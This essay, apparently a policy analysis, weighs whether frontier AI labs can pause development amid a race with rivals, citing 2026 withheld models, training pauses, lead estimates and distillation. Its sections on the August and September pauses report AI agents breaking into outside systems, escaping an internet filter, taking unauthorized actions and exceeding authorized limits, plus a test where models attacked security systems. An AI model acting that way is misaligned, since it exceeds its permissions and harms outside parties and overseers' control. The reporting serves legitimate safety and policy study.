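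The result about information has held up least well. According to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Otherwise openness helps, because teams often learn that they are too far apart for cutting corners to be worthwhile. Embedded evaluators and published risk reports reveal how advanced each lab is as well as how safe, so the finding applies to them. If Anthropic is right that AI competition has no finish line, small leads are probably less decisive and openness is probably safer.

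### Whether talk of a race helps to cause one

In an assurance game, what leaders say about their rivals can change the outcome. When Amodei writes that authoritarian countries would keep going, American labs and officials have less reason to expect restraint from anyone. When Chinese officials read that Anthropic hopes democracies will secure "a commanding lead by 2028", they have less reason to think an American offer to slow down is sincere. Both sides then have more reason to race. Amodei has called the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling, but that description better fits the belief that nobody will stop, because it directly influences the people who could stop.

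Anthropic's best answer is that the competition doesn't depend on Anthropic's rhetoric. The company notes that China launched major programs to build its own chip industry years before the United States restricted chip exports. That is good evidence that China wanted technological independence regardless of those restrictions, but weaker evidence that it would build superintelligence at any risk.

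Anthropic also argues that a large American lead would make safety talks with China, which it supports, more productive. A lead gives the United States more to bargain with. However, a country two years behind has an obvious reason to reject a freeze that would keep it there, and it may want to catch up before it negotiates.

The company's proposals for verification answer the objection better, because they give rivals a way to earn trust. In November, Amodei also welcomed a new hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. A leader makes a joint slowdown more likely by saying he would stop if others did and explaining how everyone could check, and less likely by saying only that his side must stay ahead. Anthropic published a document of each kind within three weeks in 2026.

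## The pauses and withheld models of 2026

The labs' actions in 2026 are better evidence of how they act under race pressure than their leaders' offers. Anthropic and OpenAI each kept at least one powerful model from the public that year, and each interrupted some of its training. Google limited early access to a new model, and Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model. These pauses were unilateral, since no rival had promised to stop in return. Anthropic said in June that unilateral pauses accomplish much less than a joint one.

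The pauses and withheld models of 2026 are evidence of restraint only if danger prompted them and the lab gave up something it wanted. A lab shows little restraint by delaying a model it couldn't have sold yet, or by stopping one experiment while the rest of its research speeds up.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24. On April 7 the company announced the model but said it would not make it generally available. In the system card, its report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic attributed the decision to a "large increase in capabilities". The main worry was hacking. According to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*, Anthropic claimed that Mythos could find unknown flaws in software and build working attacks on them with minimal human guidance.

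Anthropic gave roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, access to Mythos through a closed program for cyber defense, as Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* describes. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, to everyone.

Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by delaying Mythos, as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*. He was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticized Anthropic's response to the backlash over its leaked draft of an AI safety bill. The delay was one of nine decisions that Amodei said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. He counted it from February, which makes it about four months long. But labs normally test a model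 for a while before they sell it, and only nine weeks passed between the April announcement and the release of Fable 5. The model's danger probably accounts for a delay of between nine weeks and four months.

Anthropic did have a lead to sacrifice. By its own figures, Mythos scored 77.8 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 57.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.2. Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, the day after the Mythos announcement, but it ranked behind models that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already selling. So Anthropic held Mythos back when no public model was close to it, which is when a company gives up least by waiting. Its own researchers also had access to the model throughout. The company gave up mostly revenue and a head start with customers, and much less of its technical lead.

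Anthropic may not have been able to sell Mythos widely in April anyway. R&D World argues that a shortage of computing power probably also shaped the decision to withhold it. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped subscribers from using Claude through outside agent software, and its website had been available only 98.73 percent of the time over the previous 90 days. Big Technology likewise asked whether talk of danger was a cover story for a lack of compute. Neither publication had direct evidence, and the hacking risk was serious enough that the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned major banks about it. Both explanations could be true, in which case Anthropic gave up less by withholding Mythos for safety than Amodei's account suggests, because it would have had to ration the model anyway.

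An unauthorized group also gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches. By October, Anthropic itself was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The restriction therefore gave the partners a real but temporary benefit, since they had about six months to repair their systems before a rival could offer attackers something similar.

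Later in June the White House imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and its more restricted twin, Mythos 5, offline, an interruption Anthropic did not choose. Officials blamed a jailbreak. Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, says that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to fix insecure code, and that Amodei had told officials he saw no need to shut the model down. The models were still offline a week later. The episode shows that a government can stop a lab quickly, but it isn't evidence about whether labs are willing to stop voluntarily.

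### The August pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a more limited and secure way to execute code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI described these measures on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

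The attack was one of two triggers, along with early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might cross the "Critical" threshold for hacking in OpenAI's scaling policy. OpenAI had said so on August 7, and employees had told a security conference that week that the company was slowing its testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

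OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't quantify either. It says monitoring now adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power the monitored models use. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing costs of investigating the attack were probably between $4 million and $15 million, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The lost research time must have been worth more, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

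According to *OpenAI paces the frontier*, this pause was the first time OpenAI had announced limits on training and internal use. It had delayed releases before, holding back the full GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 for seven months. Withholding a release does not address the danger from training a model or using it internally, but these limits do. They had little effect on the product, though. The large run was for future versions of Astra, and Altman implied that the pause might not affect the release of Astra itself. Agence France-Presse reported that OpenAI began rolling Astra out on September 3, six days after the large run restarted.

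In OpenAI's own tests, Astra behaved better than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One test tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests that used jailbreaks, up from 59 percent. But OpenAI attributes much of Astra's better behavior to long-running projects, so the two-week pause can't explain much of it.

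On August 14, Anthropic said in a risk report that it was not slowing development broadly, although it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) added that the company had an internal model apparently stronger than Mythos and no plan to release it. It isn't clear that danger was the reason, since labs routinely build models they never sell. When OpenAI announced its pause four days later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as publicly diverging.

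On August 31, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These are simulated settings in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards. Four incidents prompted the pause. In three, Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. In the fourth, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its test systems (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

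Anthropic also halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside partners and gave no date for resuming them, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. It briefly paused its internal tests, then restarted them with new protections. Since early April it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Pretraining researchers also worked on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing new features. That is more staff than a two-week pause would suggest. But while outside evaluations are halted, the lab loses one of its ways of learning that a model is dangerous.

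The late disclosure seems unlikely to have been a bid for publicity. A company seeking publicity for its restraint would have announced it in mid-August, when OpenAI was getting the credit. But anyone who relied on Anthropic's August 14 statement would have believed that nothing important had stopped.

METR's review of Anthropic gives some idea of how much these pauses slowed the company. METR's researchers, who worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, estimated that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. They also estimated that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and the effect of a pause of a few weeks could easily be lost in a measure taken over many months. Still, Anthropic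 was stopping some of its riskiest training in a year when its overall progress was accelerating.

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to have overlapped, so each lab fell less far behind its closest competitor than it would have by pausing alone. Smaller rivals continued, and 9to5Mac reported that Musk's company released Grok 4.6 on August 12. Similar accidents had led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause within weeks of each other, without any agreement between them.

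### OpenAI's second pause and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped again within a month of restarting its large run. On September 20, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run, then said it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

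On paper this is the broadest halt of the year, because frontier training now depends heavily on models using tools. Its length is unknown, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced an end to it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, guessed without giving a source that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about six weeks that autumn. If the halt was still in force in December, it would be the strongest example of unilateral restraint so far. If it ended quietly in early October, it was about as long as the one in August.

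A few days after that announcement, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do. On September 1, OpenAI had called an earlier version of Astra its most aligned model to date and said it was far more likely than its predecessor to stay within such limits. The next version fell short within a month, which suggests that the improvement was fragile. It also suggests that the tests worked and that OpenAI acted on them even when the result was commercially inconvenient.

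This case comes closest to a lab holding back while its rivals advanced. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking article about Amodei's November essay, lists what others released in the meantime. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and it says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic released two models on November 9. China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and it scored only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI was still selling, on one index.

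More than two months after the report, OpenAI had therefore lost some ground in the market, but that does not show it had fallen behind in what it could build. According to Freedom Bunker, people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic said in late November that both companies had unreleased models that were far more capable than anything they had shipped and too dangerous to release. Those sources are anonymous and may exaggerate. If they are right, the companies were still competing, but out of public view.

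Hassabis endorsed pacing in September, but there is little evidence that Google slowed down. 9to5Google reported on September 30 that the company had announced Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model, and Business Today reported that access was restricted at first. Labs stage their launches for many reasons, including a shortage of computing power, and within weeks Google was rolling out Gemini 4 models one after another. It has announced no halt in training, though Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google, said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

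### Two accounts of Anthropic's pretraining delay

Anthropic has described the delay to its next model to two different audiences, first in the share prospectus it filed on October 26 and then in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei published that piece on November 30, eleven days after the shares began trading.

| | Prospectus, October | Essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "More than a month" | "At least six weeks", from November to January |
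| Purpose | Protecting model weights and intellectual property from theft | Protecting model weights and improving alignment |
| Link to incidents | Reports them, but attributes the delay to the risk of theft | No incident, or credible concern about one, caused the delay |
| Place in the document | A risk to investors | A voluntary step toward the rules he wants in law |

The two accounts are consistent, since six weeks is more than a month and nothing suggests that they describe separate delays. Headlines such as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* were misleading, because Anthropic had postponed the start of a training run rather than stopped one in progress. At the time of the filing, the original start date in November hadn't arrived.

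The difference in purpose matters more. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. They are Anthropic's most valuable property, so even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might spend a month protecting them. Improving alignment before training a stronger model is closer to the restraint that a moderate catastrophe estimate might depend on, but that reason appears only in the later account. The company may have added alignment work after October, or it may have tailored the prospectus to its readers. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used the filing to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

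Amodei says the extra time has helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, build locked-down computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and move dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment and security. More than 100 others are following. The number of security issues is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were. The transfers are better evidence, because those people would otherwise have been making Claude more capable.

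Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller-scale work has continued, and according to the Russian magazine Profile, he concedes in a footnote that it will let Anthropic recover part of the lost time, though far from all of it. He also says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

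Anthropic had two other holds in place by then. One is a pause on general releases that lasts until the company gets better at detecting misuse. The other, a delay to one model's full internal deployment, is more unusual because it deprives Anthropic's own researchers of a better tool. Amodei announced the delay without giving dates, although he gave them for pretraining.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also limits internal use by waiting 14 days before a new frontier model helps build later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Amodei calls the rule an experiment, says the wait may get longer, and argues that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to build its successor. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one he wants Congress to require.

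How much the rule slows Anthropic depends on how much better each new model is at research than the one before. If a new model would let researchers work 10 percent faster than they do with its predecessor, they lose 1.4 days of work at the old pace by going without it for 14 days. If it would double their speed, they lose 14 days. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic built up over a series of models, so any one of them probably adds far less, and the rule probably now sets Anthropic back a few days per model. It would have a larger effect if AI began to accelerate research sharply, which is the situation it is meant for.

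It is also in tension with the company's business plan. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the plan depends on "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic tells investors that its business will lose to rivals without it. A company that believes this has a strong reason to keep the wait short or to define safety work broadly.

### How far outsiders can trust the dates

The sceptics' best point, made in a Tech Trenches post, is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The post compares the pretraining delay with the rule Anthropic offered in June, to slow down if its rivals verifiably did. The new delay doesn't depend on rivals, but Anthropic still decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough to end it.

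One LessWrong commenter suggested that the delay could be real but mean little, because Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some new models and may now be spending its time and computing power on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Others suspected an ordinary missed deadline. Freedom Bunker quotes an X user who accused Amodei of missing his schedule by six weeks and then asking the government to make his competitors wait for him.

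The prospectus makes it less likely that Anthropic simply missed a deadline. Anthropic told investors before the November date arrived that it had chosen to delay, and calling an involuntary delay a choice in a prospectus would invite lawsuits. The prospectus doesn't rule out that the delay fell in a natural break between models, because a company can truthfully say it chose a delay that did little to set it back.

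Sceptics also point out that Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the shares were listed. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told CNBC. But these releases aren't evidence against the pretraining delay, since a model on sale in early November must have finished pretraining before the delay began. A delay that starts in November will affect products some time in 2027. If Anthropic's next generation then arrives when outsiders would have expected it without a delay, the sceptics will have a much better case.

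The jump in Anthropic's share price on the day of the essay is also weak evidence for the sceptics, since part of it may have been a rebound. The shares had fallen to $73.85 on November 25, below the listing price of $83, and had recovered to about $92 before the essay appeared.

However, a fake delay would be a strange risk to take. Another LessWrong commenter argued that someone would expose it, which seems likely given that Anthropic's own employees publicly contradicted the company about extinction that year. A third thought Amodei would not throw away the trust Anthropic has for such a minor gain, unless superintelligence were only months away. That exception is uncomfortable because honesty about a pause would matter most in those months.

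In his reply to the November essay, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances in ways that aren't obvious. Anthropic's August pause fits the last description, since it followed break-ins that the company had to report to the victims. The pretraining delay fits the first description better, if Amodei is right that no incident caused it.

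Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices from the inside, so METR could presumably check when pretraining was due to start, when it started, and whether anyone broke the 14-day rule. Anthropic has not said that METR will do so, and the redactions in the November report show that the company still controls what the public learns.

### The cases compared

| Case | What stopped | What continued | How long | What outsiders could check | Rivals meanwhile |
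|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | General release | Use by staff and about 50 partners | Nine weeks from the announcement; four months by Amodei's count | That it wasn't on general sale | Meta released Muse Spark |
| OpenAI's August pause | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Smaller runs; products | Two weeks; largest run until August 28 | Little beyond OpenAI's statements | Grok 4.6; Anthropic also paused some training |
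| Anthropic's August pause | Riskier training environments; outside cyber evaluations | Most development | Several weeks; no end date for the evaluations | METR was inside from August 12 | OpenAI also paused some training |
| OpenAI's September pause | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | No end announced | Little beyond OpenAI's statements | Gemini 4 models; Claude Fable 5.2; Kimi K3.1 Pro |
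| GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Over two months by early December | That it wasn't on sale | As in the row above |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Unrestricted access at launch | No halt in training announced | Unclear | Who could get access | Claude Fable 5.2; Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Start of pretraining | Smaller-scale research; products | At least six weeks, to January | METR, if Anthropic lets it report | Gemini 4 Neon; Kimi K3.1 Pro |

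The public can easily see when a lab withholds a release, but this kind of restraint does the least to reduce danger inside the lab. Delaying training does more, though outsiders mostly have to rely on the lab's own account of the dates.

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down several times, for weeks at a time and at some loss to themselves. This refutes the crudest version of the race argument, that a lab can't slow down at all while its rivals keep going. But they slowed down when they had a lead, when their closest rival was in similar trouble, or when an accident had left them little choice. Anthropic's pretraining delay may be an exception, since Google was releasing models quickly at the time and Amodei says no incident prompted it, but the delay is short and not yet over.

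The events of 2026 give a leader some evidence for expecting brief unilateral pauses. They don't support an estimate that depends on a lab stopping for a year while others overtake it, because no lab has yet paused for a long time and been passed by its competitors.

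## How long a lab could pause before rivals caught up

A lab that is ahead can pause to work on safety and still be ahead when it resumes, as long as the pause is shorter than its lead. If the closest rival, working at full speed, needs three months to match what the lab has now, the lab can pause for three months before the rival catches up. It could pause for longer only if its lead were bigger or the rival were slower.

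### How big the leads are

In the passage of his November essay that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei wrote that American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The first figure limits how long one American lab could pause alone before another caught up, and the second limits how long they could all pause together before Chinese labs did. He didn't explain how he arrived at either figure, and he presumably knows much more about Anthropic's unreleased models than about anyone else's.

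Outsiders can judge the gap between labs only from the models they release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data through December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January, up from three in its earlier comparison. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but some come from elsewhere, and Anthropic says that Chinese labs increasingly keep their strongest models closed. The UK AI Security Institute has estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber tasks alone.

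Lags like these compare a rival's new model with the leader's older ones, which can understate how long the leader could pause before being caught. Kimi K2.6, an open model from China's Moonshot AI, came out on April 20, 2026, and scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had beaten that score the previous November, so Kimi was about five months behind. But if the American labs had halted that week, Moonshot would have had to match GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi and which scored 159.4, nearly 8 points higher. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate Moonshot would have needed between six and seven months. All of these scores are uncertain, though, and Epoch's range for Kimi, 148 to 159, overlaps with its range for GPT-5.5 Pro, which starts at 156.

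In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese models were six to seven months behind American ones. It said the true gap was probably about two months larger, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese labs seem to rush theirs out. It also estimated that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs couldn't follow American work closely.

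| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, November 2026 | American labs with one another | Rarely more than a few months |
| Amodei, November 2026 | American models with Chinese ones | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Released Chinese models with the American frontier | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models with best closed ones | 4 months on average |
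| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | Released Chinese models with American ones | 6 to 7 months |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | The same, if Chinese labs couldn't follow closely | 13 to 14 months |

### How followers depend on the leader

ChinaTalk compares the Chinese labs to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and can keep up with much less effort because there is less wind. The best-known way for a lab to save effort like this is distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those outputs, and of using American models as tools in their own research.

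A follower also saves effort by adopting training techniques that others have already shown to work. If it waits a few months, it can buy the same training data, or the same practice environments for reinforcement learning, at a fraction of the original price. It can also read the leader's blog posts or steal its secrets. ChinaTalk adds that ideas spread at San Francisco house parties.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has tried to measure how much distillation is worth, and ChinaTalk builds on its estimate:

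1. The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as the top Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead.
3. Distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months.
4. The remaining lead is therefore about 6.5 months.

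The result is encouragingly close to the gap Epoch measures. But the third step rests on scarce evidence, such as experiments that the Chinese lab DeepSeek ran with its R1 model. Something else could account for the missing months, such as Chinese labs getting more out of each chip. Moonshot denies that the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credits changes to its design, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese efficiency explains much, because labs with more computing power can run more experiments and because China's discoveries spread to American labs too. If anything, it thinks 6.5 months is too low, since distillation is only one way to follow the leading labs.

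If following helps this much, a leader that stops releasing better models also slows the labs behind it, because they lose new outputs to train on and newly proven methods to copy. This is the main reason to doubt the common assumption that China would continue at the same speed until it took the lead.

A halt at Anthropic would probably slow other American labs much less than it slowed Moonshot. OpenAI and Google have the chips and staff to keep going without Anthropic's outputs.

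American labs may also already be cutting off this help. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defenses have reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its own testers, who once recovered a model's hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts, now succeed in under 1 percent. If the defenses hold, the lead should grow, but a pause would then slow Chinese labs less, because they would already be working mostly on their own.

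ChinaTalk doubts the defenses will hold completely, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to keep rivals from copying its coding skills. When Claude edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can see each step. A rival can train on those steps and check the resulting code by running it.

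China appears to have drawn most heavily on American models in this kind of autonomous programming, which is also where Chinese models come closest to American ones. Programming is the ability a model most needs to help build its successor or break into other people's systems, so the American lead may be shortest in the abilities that would make a lab want to pause.

### What a pause would do to the lead

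If a leader halts completely, its remaining lead is the original lead minus the progress its rival makes during the halt. Suppose, for illustration, that the lead is 6.5 months and the halt lasts six months. If the rival continues at full speed, the leader resumes half a month ahead. If the rival slows to half speed, it makes only three months of progress, and the leader resumes 3.5 months ahead.

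The longest halt that a leader can afford is its lead divided by its rival's speed. The leads in this table are also illustrative.

| Lead at the start | Longest halt if the rival keeps full speed | Longest halt if the rival drops to half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months, as over a close American rival | 3 months | 6 months |
| 6.5 months, as over China | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| 12 months, the top of Amodei's range for China | 12 months | 24 months |

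The last column is optimistic because a follower wouldn't slow down on the first day. It would still be behind the leader's existing models and could keep learning from them. If it ran at full speed for the first four months of the six-month halt and half speed for the last two, it would make five months of progress, and a 6.5-month lead would shrink to 1.5 months.

Few people propose a complete halt, and ChinaTalk examines two milder policies it considers more realistic. In the first, the United States limits what labs can use in research, for example by capping their computing power or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase a sizable part of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

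Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power that the last one took. By the Institute for Progress's figures, a 16-fold advantage in computing power, which is four doublings, gives American labs an underlying lead of 13 months. If every doubling adds the same amount, each adds about 3.25 months, so giving up half of their computing power would cut that lead to about 9.75 months. If rivals still made up half of the lead by following, about five months would be left. If they made up a fixed 6.5 months, just over three would be left. If the labs gave up three quarters of their computing power, between zero and about three months would be left.

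These conversions are rough. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage equals a lead of one to two years, while the Institute for Progress's figures imply about 11 months. Under the longer estimate, the same sacrifice takes more months off the lead, but the lead is also longer to begin with.

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, labs keep building at full speed but wait longer to release each new model. If they wait an extra six months, Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the two countries' public models might barely change, while the gap between what American labs have internally and what Chinese labs have could widen. ChinaTalk acknowledges that this isn't pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before. Labs get more time to test a model before the public gets it, but they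 could still build a dangerous model just as soon. Delaying release therefore protects the lead best but provides the least extra time to prevent a loss of control.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its labs without an agreement with China and still stay ahead. It concedes that nobody knows what pacing would look like, and that estimates of how much China gains by following vary a good deal.

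Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought reaches a similar conclusion in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He argues that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power, not being a few months ahead in research. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American lab could match the Chinese lab's research with about 29 percent of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. It could therefore let the Chinese lab catch up and still have enough computing power to pull ahead again.

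Parrack's argument fits a national slowdown better than a pause at one company, since Anthropic has no such advantage over Google. It also fails if the models don't stay secret. He calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by stealing a model's weights, and says that labs aren't on track to protect themselves against a determined state. A lab may have to use some of its lead to improve security so that it can keep the rest. Anthropic gives security as one of the main purposes of its six-week pretraining delay.

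### Whether China is falling further behind

The gap may already be growing. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 restricts overseas data centers that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that such remote access makes up nearly a quarter of China's computing power, and smuggled chips another fifth. If China lost both completely, it would have a little over half its present computing power. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would put it a bit less than three months further behind.

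Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* also suggests that the gap could reach nine months, though it attributes much of the change to the crackdown on distillation. The first signs are consistent with a wider gap. VOA says that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model, due in November, was behind schedule and might not appear until 2027. It also cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that the company's major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power.

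But a total loss is unlikely. The Commerce Department will consider exemption requests case by case, and middlemen may find data centers in other countries. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are also believed to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. Even a much longer lead over China wouldn't help Anthropic pause alone, because its closest rivals are American.

### How much time safety work needs

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but American labs are only a few months apart. A lab with a three-month lead could pause for three months before a rival at full speed caught up, or six months if the rival slowed to half speed. If all the American labs paused together, Amodei's figures imply that Chinese models would catch up in 6 to 12 months. The pause could last a full year before that happened only at the top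 of his range, or if China slowed down too.

Delaying dangerous capabilities by a year is also harder than pausing one activity for a year. Lifland uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how long different measures would delay AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
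|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using each new model in AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research would continue, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. These estimates are all midpoints of very wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model, assumptions Lifland calls generous. Even so, Amodei's proposed waiting period would provide less than half of the shorter delay he thinks would make a large difference.

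Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up the safety research. He therefore thinks safety needs many years, and so probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate that agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

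The two men are partly answering different questions. Amodei claimed in September that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which would be true if it fell from 25 percent to 10. Lifland is asking how long it would take to make the risk very small, and getting from 10 percent to 1 could well take many more years. But Amodei has also said that the risk can become very small, and he hasn't explained why he expects the necessary work to take so little time. He points out that today's models offer researchers "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. That is a good reason to think extra time would help, but it doesn't show how much is enough. Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so Lifland's longer estimate seems the safer one to plan around.

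The time available may also be shorter than the measured lead, because a government won't necessarily let its companies use all of it. Zilan Qian of GovAI asked people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need before it felt comfortable slowing down. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer, and that policy seemed to be based on the assumption that a larger lead was always better. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts". If officials insisted on staying at least six months ahead, a 6.5-month lead would allow a pause of only two weeks.

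Qian thinks much of this anxiety is misplaced. For instance, people cite China's electricity supply, which is about twice as large as America's, but extra power is of little use without the advanced chips that China lacks. She may be right about the facts, but mistaken fears can still prevent a slowdown.

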